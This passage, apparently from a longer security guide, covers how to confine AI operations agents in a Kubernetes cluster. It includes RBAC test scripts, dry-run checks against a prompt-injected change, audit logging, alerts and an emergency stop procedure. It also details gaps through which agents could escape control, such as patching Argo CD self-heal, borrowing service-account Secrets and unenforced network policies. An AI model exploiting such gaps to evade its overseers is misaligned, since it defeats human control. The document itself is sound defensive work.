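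The first permission lets the agents get around two of the owner's other limits. RBAC stops them from reading Secrets outside their own namespace, but anyone who can patch a workload can use its service account and the Secrets in its namespace. The agents can therefore use Argo CD's cluster-wide permissions. The owner also relies on reviewed pull requests to stop the agents from mounting more host folders, but they can patch their own Deployment without a pull request, and their namespace is exempt from the Pod security standards that would reject such a mount. The exemption exists because the Pod already mounts two host folders. Supplying those files another way would let the owner enforce the Restricted standard, which the owner plans to do.

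The Critical Risk Protocol requires the agents to get the user's confirmation before they scale anything to zero. RBAC doesn't enforce this rule, so an admission policy should. The agents can also read the gateway's token because they share its Pod. Moving the gateway into its own namespace, where the agents have no permissions, would prevent this and keep agent restarts from interrupting the gateway.

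### What self-heal can and can't repair

The owner relies on Argo CD's self-heal setting to reverse manual changes within about three minutes. This is consistent with the defaults, under which Argo CD checks for changes every two to three minutes and self-heal waits five seconds before trying again to apply the version in Git.

Self-heal is useful for cleaning up mistakes, but it's a weak limit on these agents. They can patch the ConfigMap that sets the checking interval, the Application that turns self-heal on, and the workloads that run Argo CD. Self-heal also acts only after a change, so it can't undo the leak if a patched workload has already sent a password somewhere. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, automatic sync doesn't retry a commit after a failed attempt to apply it, so one broken file may leave an application unprotected.

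The owner can fix this by removing the agents' write access to Argo CD's namespace and to all Applications, except for the refresh annotation. An alert whenever self-heal reverses a change would also help, since each reversal means someone changed the cluster outside Git. The owner would lose little by removing the agents' other direct writes too, because self-heal also reverses their emergency scaling and rollbacks if Git sets the replica count or the image.

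### Network policies that nothing enforces

Each application namespace has a network policy meant to block all traffic except what other policies allow. The owner notes that OrbStack, the cluster's platform, doesn't enforce network policies, so for now they only document what the owner wants. The agents may therefore be able to connect to the secret manager or Argo CD, and only those services' own logins would keep them out.

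The owner lists moving to a network plugin that enforces the policies as low priority and high effort. That priority is reasonable if the concern is outside attackers, because the cluster is on a private network. But the owner also names misbehaving agents as a main risk, and the policies were supposed to contain them. The RBAC repairs should still come first, because they take an afternoon and close the larger gaps. Until the plugin changes, the owner should require a login for every internal service, using credentials that the agents don't have.

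One line of the security page still describes the agents' access through kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line client, as limited to their own namespace. That was true until version 1.4.0 of the set-up added the cluster-wide role. Documentation goes out of date in most clusters, so an audit also has to query the API server.

### Asking the API server what an account may do

Kubernetes' *kubectl auth can-i* documents a command that checks whether the API server would allow an action. A tester can run it as a service account by adding the account's name, but needs permission to impersonate that account, as Arch Linux's *kubectl auth can-i* notes.

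For the shop, the main test covers the five protected namespaces. Six kinds of object and four write verbs make 120 checks, and six cluster-scoped kinds add 24:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
account=system:serviceaccount:agent-gateway:k8s-server
result=0

expect_no() {
  answer=$(kubectl auth can-i "$@" --as="$account" 2>/dev/null)
  case "$answer" in
    no*) ;;
    *) echo "unexpected: $* = ${answer:-no answer}"; result=1 ;;
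  esac
}

for verb in create update patch delete; do
  for namespace in kube-system agents agent-gateway gitops policy; do
    for kind in pods deployments.apps configmaps secrets \
        rolebindings.rbac.authorization.k8s.io \
        networkpolicies.networking.k8s.io; do
      expect_no "$verb" "$kind" --namespace="$namespace"
    done
  done
  for kind in nodes namespaces \
      clusterroles.rbac.authorization.k8s.io \
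      clusterrolebindings.rbac.authorization.k8s.io \
      validatingadmissionpolicies.admissionregistration.k8s.io \
      validatingadmissionpolicybindings.admissionregistration.k8s.io; do
    expect_no "$verb" "$kind" --all-namespaces
  done
done
exit $result
```

The script treats a missing answer as a failure, because a query that never reached the API server proves nothing. The shop runs it for all four of its agent accounts (ops-agent, k8s-server, k8s-reader and k8s-memory). The 576 checks in total take a few minutes at most.

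The 144 checks leave some gaps:

- **Protected objects in application namespaces.** The binding that limits k8s-server in prod-payments is itself in prod-payments. Checking Roles, RoleBindings and NetworkPolicies in the eight application namespaces adds 96 checks per account.
- **New namespaces.** The script wouldn't test the shop's fourteenth namespace, `backups`. It should fetch the current list of namespaces and leave out the eight where the agent may work. Each new namespace then adds 24 checks without anyone editing the script.
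- **Permissions on named objects.** If a role allows patching only the Deployment called `gateway`, a query about Deployments in general returns "no".
- **Namespace objects.** A Role can allow changes to its own Namespace object, so this query has to name each namespace in turn.
- **Other kinds and verbs.** Six kinds are a sample, and the four verbs don't include impersonating an account or creating a token for it.

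A full listing closes most of these gaps. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* recommends adding `--list` to the command to print an account's permissions in one namespace. In the shop's protected namespaces, k8s-server should have only the basic permissions that every authenticated account gets, so a reviewer can treat any other listed permission as a finding. Neither the script nor the listing includes permissions an account could gain by using other identities, so the team still has to calculate effective reach separately.

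The account that runs these tests needs permission to impersonate the four agent accounts. It can then do anything they can, so it belongs in the inventory of protected components. It shouldn't have permission to impersonate anyone else.

### Submitting forbidden changes as dry runs

A permission query doesn't run admission control. The shop's k8s-server has permission to patch checkout, so the query returns "yes" even though the restart-only rule blocks almost every patch. To test that rule, someone has to submit a patch.

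A server-side dry run does this safely. The API server takes the request through authorization, admission and validation, and returns the object it would have stored, but stores nothing. Kubernetes guarantees that a dry run has no other side effects. This command tests the rule with the change from the hostile log line:

```bash
kubectl patch deployment checkout --namespace=prod-payments \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agent-gateway:k8s-server \
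  --dry-run=server --patch '{"spec":{"replicas":0}}'
```

The shop's list of dry runs is short:

| Account | Change to checkout | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| k8s-server | New restart time | Accepted |
| k8s-server | Different image | Refused by agent-restart-only |
| k8s-server | Different service account | Refused by agent-restart-only |
| k8s-server | Zero copies | Refused by agent-restart-only |
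| k8s-memory | New memory limit | Accepted |
| k8s-memory | Different image | Refused by the memory webhook |

A script should check the reason for each refusal. The API server rejects a dry run if the request would trigger a webhook that might have side effects. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* specifies status 400 for this. A test that checks only for a refusal would count this as a successful block, although the same change might pass as a real request. The shop's memory webhook only compares two objects, so its configuration can declare that it has no side effects. A webhook that counts restarts has to skip the count during dry runs and declare that it does so.

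A test can also make a working policy look broken. If it sets checkout's image to the one already in use, the patch changes nothing and the policy correctly accepts it. Each forbidden patch therefore has to make a real change.

These dry runs don't show whether the agent-boundary policy would block a forbidden change that the RoleBindings allowed. When k8s-server tries to patch a Deployment in agent-gateway, RBAC refuses the request before the policy runs. The shop therefore tests the policy in a disposable cluster built from the same Git files, where it gives k8s-server a cluster-wide write role and repeats the forbidden changes. The policy should then refuse them by itself. This test would expose a mistake like the one in Podala Narasimha's caller condition.

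A dry run needs the same permissions as the real change, so a read-only agent can't produce the preview that an engineer sees before approving the change. The tool server that will make the change has to produce the preview.

Since a dry run stores nothing, it doesn't show how an operator or a GitOps controller would react to a change. It doesn't test the network or the gateway either. The shop tests those separately:

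- From a Pod with the agent's labels, a tester tries to connect to the API server and to a tool server. Both attempts should fail. In the audited home cluster, a test like this would show that the network policies have no effect.
- Using the agent's Git token, a tester opens a pull request that edits the agent's own role, then tries to merge it. The merge should fail.
- Through the staging gateway, a tester asks for a restart that needs approval, approves it, and sends the same call twice. The second call should wait for a new approval.

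### Permitted work and repeat runs

Tests that check only for refusals can pass when the agent can't do its job. If someone deletes k8s-server's RoleBindings by mistake, all 144 checks still return "no". The two accepted changes in the table guard against this. The shop also checks that k8s-reader can fetch logs and that the on-call engineers can still restart a service themselves. It's better to find broken access in a test than during an incident, when a tired engineer may fix it by granting too much.

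The shop runs the tests after every change to a role, binding, operator, admission policy or namespace, and after every Kubernetes upgrade. It also runs them each night in case someone has changed a binding by hand. The Kubernetes security checklist sets a maximum of 24 months between access reviews, which is far too long for permissions that an agent uses every day. The Git pipeline can run the tests in the disposable cluster before a merge, so a pull request that widens the agent's access fails its checks.

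### Keeping a record the agent can't alter

The API server's audit log shows what each account tried to do, including the attempts that failed. Kubernetes' *Auditing* explains that the API server logs nothing until an administrator gives it a policy file. The first rule that matches a request decides how much detail the log keeps. The Metadata level records the caller, time, object and verb, while the Request level adds the content of the request. This is the shop's policy:

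```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
- level: Metadata
  resources:
  - group: ""
    resources: ["secrets", "serviceaccounts/token"]
  - group: authentication.k8s.io
    resources: ["tokenreviews"]
- level: Request
  userGroups:
  - system:serviceaccounts:agents
  - system:serviceaccounts:agent-gateway
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
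- level: Request
  resources:
  - group: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  - group: admissionregistration.k8s.io
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
- level: Metadata
```

The first rule keeps passwords and tokens out of the log. The next two record the full content of every other write by an agent account and of every change anyone makes to roles or admission rules. For a patch, the log contains the patch itself, so an investigator can see which fields the caller tried to change.

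The API server can write audit events to a file on its own machine or send them to another service. A file is easy to set up, but anyone who takes over that machine can edit it. The shop therefore sends its events to the log store outside the cluster, using a credential that can add records but not delete them. The store is in a cloud account where neither the agent nor its tool servers have a role. Customers of a managed Kubernetes service usually turn on the provider's audit log instead, and they should check who can turn it off.

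Sending events elsewhere risks losing some. By default, the API server holds up to 10,000 events in memory and drops any that arrive when the buffer is full, so a flood of requests could keep an important one out of the log. A stricter mode fails a request if the API server can't log its arrival, but an outage of the log store could then stop the whole cluster. The shop keeps the default, also writes events to a local file, and sets an alert on the metric that counts dropped events.

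According to Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*, each request gets a unique audit ID, which is included in every event logged for that request. The API server also returns this ID to the caller. If the tool server passes it to the gateway, the gateway's log can link each change in the cluster to the agent and the approval behind it.

Some actions never reach this log. Someone with direct access to etcd can change any object without an audit record, and Kubernetes warns that even the certificates used for etcd health checks often allow this. Someone who can write to the right folder on a node can start a Pod that the API server doesn't control and that runs even if admission control rejects it. The nodes and the machines that run etcd therefore need their own access logs, also stored elsewhere.

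### Refusals worth an alert

People often get 403 errors because they type the wrong namespace or try something they aren't allowed to do. A tool server runs fixed code with a few operations, so a refusal is much more informative. It means that somebody changed a role, the gateway let through a call it should have blocked, or someone else has the server's token.

| Event | What it may mean | Response |
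|---|---|---|
| RBAC or an admission policy refuses a tool server's write | A gateway error or a stolen token | Call the on-call engineer |
| ops-agent sends any request to the API server | The agent has a token and a network route it shouldn't have | Call the engineer and suspend the agent |
| Anyone except Argo CD or an administrator changes a role, binding or admission rule | A change to the boundary itself | Call the engineer |
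| One account reads many Secrets in a short time | Someone is collecting credentials | Call the engineer |
| The gateway refuses several calls in a row | A prompt injection, or an agent stuck on a task | Stop the task and notify the team |
| No audit events arrive for five minutes | A broken log connection | Call the engineer |

Podala Narasimha treats a sudden rise in refused gateway calls as a strong sign of an injection attempt in progress, and also suggests learning each account's normal behaviour and raising an alert when it uses a new verb or namespace. Learning normal behaviour suits an agent with varied tasks, but the shop's tool servers do so little that a fixed list of expected verbs and namespaces is simpler.

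The forbidden dry runs also appear in the audit log, with the name of the account that ran the tests. The shop sends the resulting alerts to a separate channel instead of suppressing them. If the nightly tests finish and no alert arrives, the alerting is broken.

### Stopping the agent

Podala Narasimha wants a single rehearsed action to be enough to disable an agent. In the paper's design, that action is revoking the agent's identity in the cluster and at the gateway. This works even if the agent's Pod keeps running, because the agent can make changes only through one of the two. The shop's ops-agent has no permissions in the cluster to revoke, so the procedure for disabling it must also cover the tool servers.

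GitOps complicates this because it can undo manual changes. If an engineer deletes k8s-server's RoleBinding by hand, Argo CD detects a difference from Git and may restore the binding within seconds. Similarly, if the audited home cluster's Git files set the number of copies of the agents' Pod to one and the owner scales it to zero, it will soon be running again.

The shop's emergency script therefore runs in this order:

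1. **Block the agent's writes.** The cluster already holds an admission policy called agent-stop, a copy of agent-boundary that refuses everything. The script puts it into force by creating its binding. Argo CD leaves the binding alone because it only removes objects that it manages.
2. **Pause Argo CD.** The script scales Argo CD's application controller to zero. Turning off automatic sync for a single application might not last, because the parent application that defines it could turn it back on. The pause also stops any pull request by the agent that someone has already merged but Argo CD hasn't applied.
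3. **Delete the tool servers' RoleBindings.** This ends their access to logs and other data, which admission control can't block.
4. **Invalidate their tokens.** The script scales the agent and tool servers to zero and deletes their service accounts. The API server then rejects even long-lived tokens. It will go on rejecting them after someone recreates the accounts, because a new account with the same name has a different internal ID.
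5. **Revoke credentials outside the cluster.** These include the agent's Git token. For an agent with a cloud role, the team would also have to block that role at the provider, since credentials it has already issued may work until they expire.
6. **Clear the gateway.** The script ends the agent's sessions and cancels any calls waiting for approval. Otherwise an engineer might approve an old request after the agent returns.

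The script finishes by repeating the permitted restart as a dry run under k8s-server's name. This dry run should now fail. If the gateway is down, the script reports that step 6 failed and completes the remaining steps. Somebody then has to clear the gateway before it goes back into service.

Stopping the agent doesn't undo its changes. Argo CD can't roll back an application while automatic sync is on, so the usual way to reverse a bad merge is to revert the commit. The team should also merge a commit that removes the agent's bindings before restarting Argo CD, which would otherwise restore every binding the script deleted. Once the team knows what went wrong, it can restore the agent's access in stages, starting with read access and ending with production writes.

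### Emergency access

Whoever runs the script needs a credential that works when the gateway doesn't. The credential also shouldn't depend on the company's identity provider, cluster DNS or a password store inside the cluster. The audited home cluster keeps its secret manager in the cluster, so its owner needs a copy of the emergency credential outside the cluster.

An ordinary administrator's credential is enough for most emergencies, but it fails if someone has deleted the RBAC binding that grants its permissions. Kubernetes reserves the system:masters group for this situation, as a "break-glass mechanism", not for daily work. Members skip every RBAC check, so they can repair RBAC itself. By default, they also skip the queues the API server uses when it's overloaded. That would help in an outage like OpenAI's, but not if the server had stopped responding.

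A credential this powerful is hard to cancel. It is usually a client certificate, and Kubernetes has no way to revoke one certificate. The team would have to replace the authority that signed it, which can itself disrupt the cluster. Anyone who can read the key file can use it, because Kubernetes doesn't support a password on the key. The shop keeps two emergency credentials:

- An administrator's account in a group of its own, which on-call engineers can use after a second person agrees. Deleting one binding cancels it.
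- A system:masters certificate with a short lifetime, encrypted and stored offline, for when RBAC is broken. The platform team issues a new one before the old one expires and after every use.

Any use of either credential alerts the whole platform team. The agent and its tool servers must not be able to read the credentials, so the shop doesn't keep them in the vault that supplies the tool servers' passwords.

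### A rehearsal with the gateway down

OpenAI had no emergency route to its overloaded API servers during the 2024 outage. A rehearsal can reveal that kind of gap before an outage. The shop holds one every three months, first in the disposable cluster and then in production, with an engineer who didn't write the procedure.

The platform team first scales the gateway to zero while the agent is working on a harmless task in staging. The engineer must then find the emergency credential, log in without the gateway or the identity provider, and run the script. The team measures the time until the API server rejects k8s-server's next write. The team then waits ten minutes, well past Argo CD's longest checking interval, and confirms that no binding has come back. The engineer also restarts one service by hand, since people will have to do the agent's work while it is off.

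The exercise also includes recovery. The team restarts the gateway and checks that no old approvals remain, then restores the agent's access through Git and removes the agent-stop binding. It runs the full set of tests, including those for permitted changes, and replaces the credential the engineer used.

In the disposable cluster, the team also tries harder versions, such as making the API server unreachable. The script's cluster steps then all fail because they are requests to the API server, so the engineer has to block the agent's network at the cloud provider and revoke its Git token and its access to the model. The shop keeps the instructions for this and the cloud account login outside the cluster.
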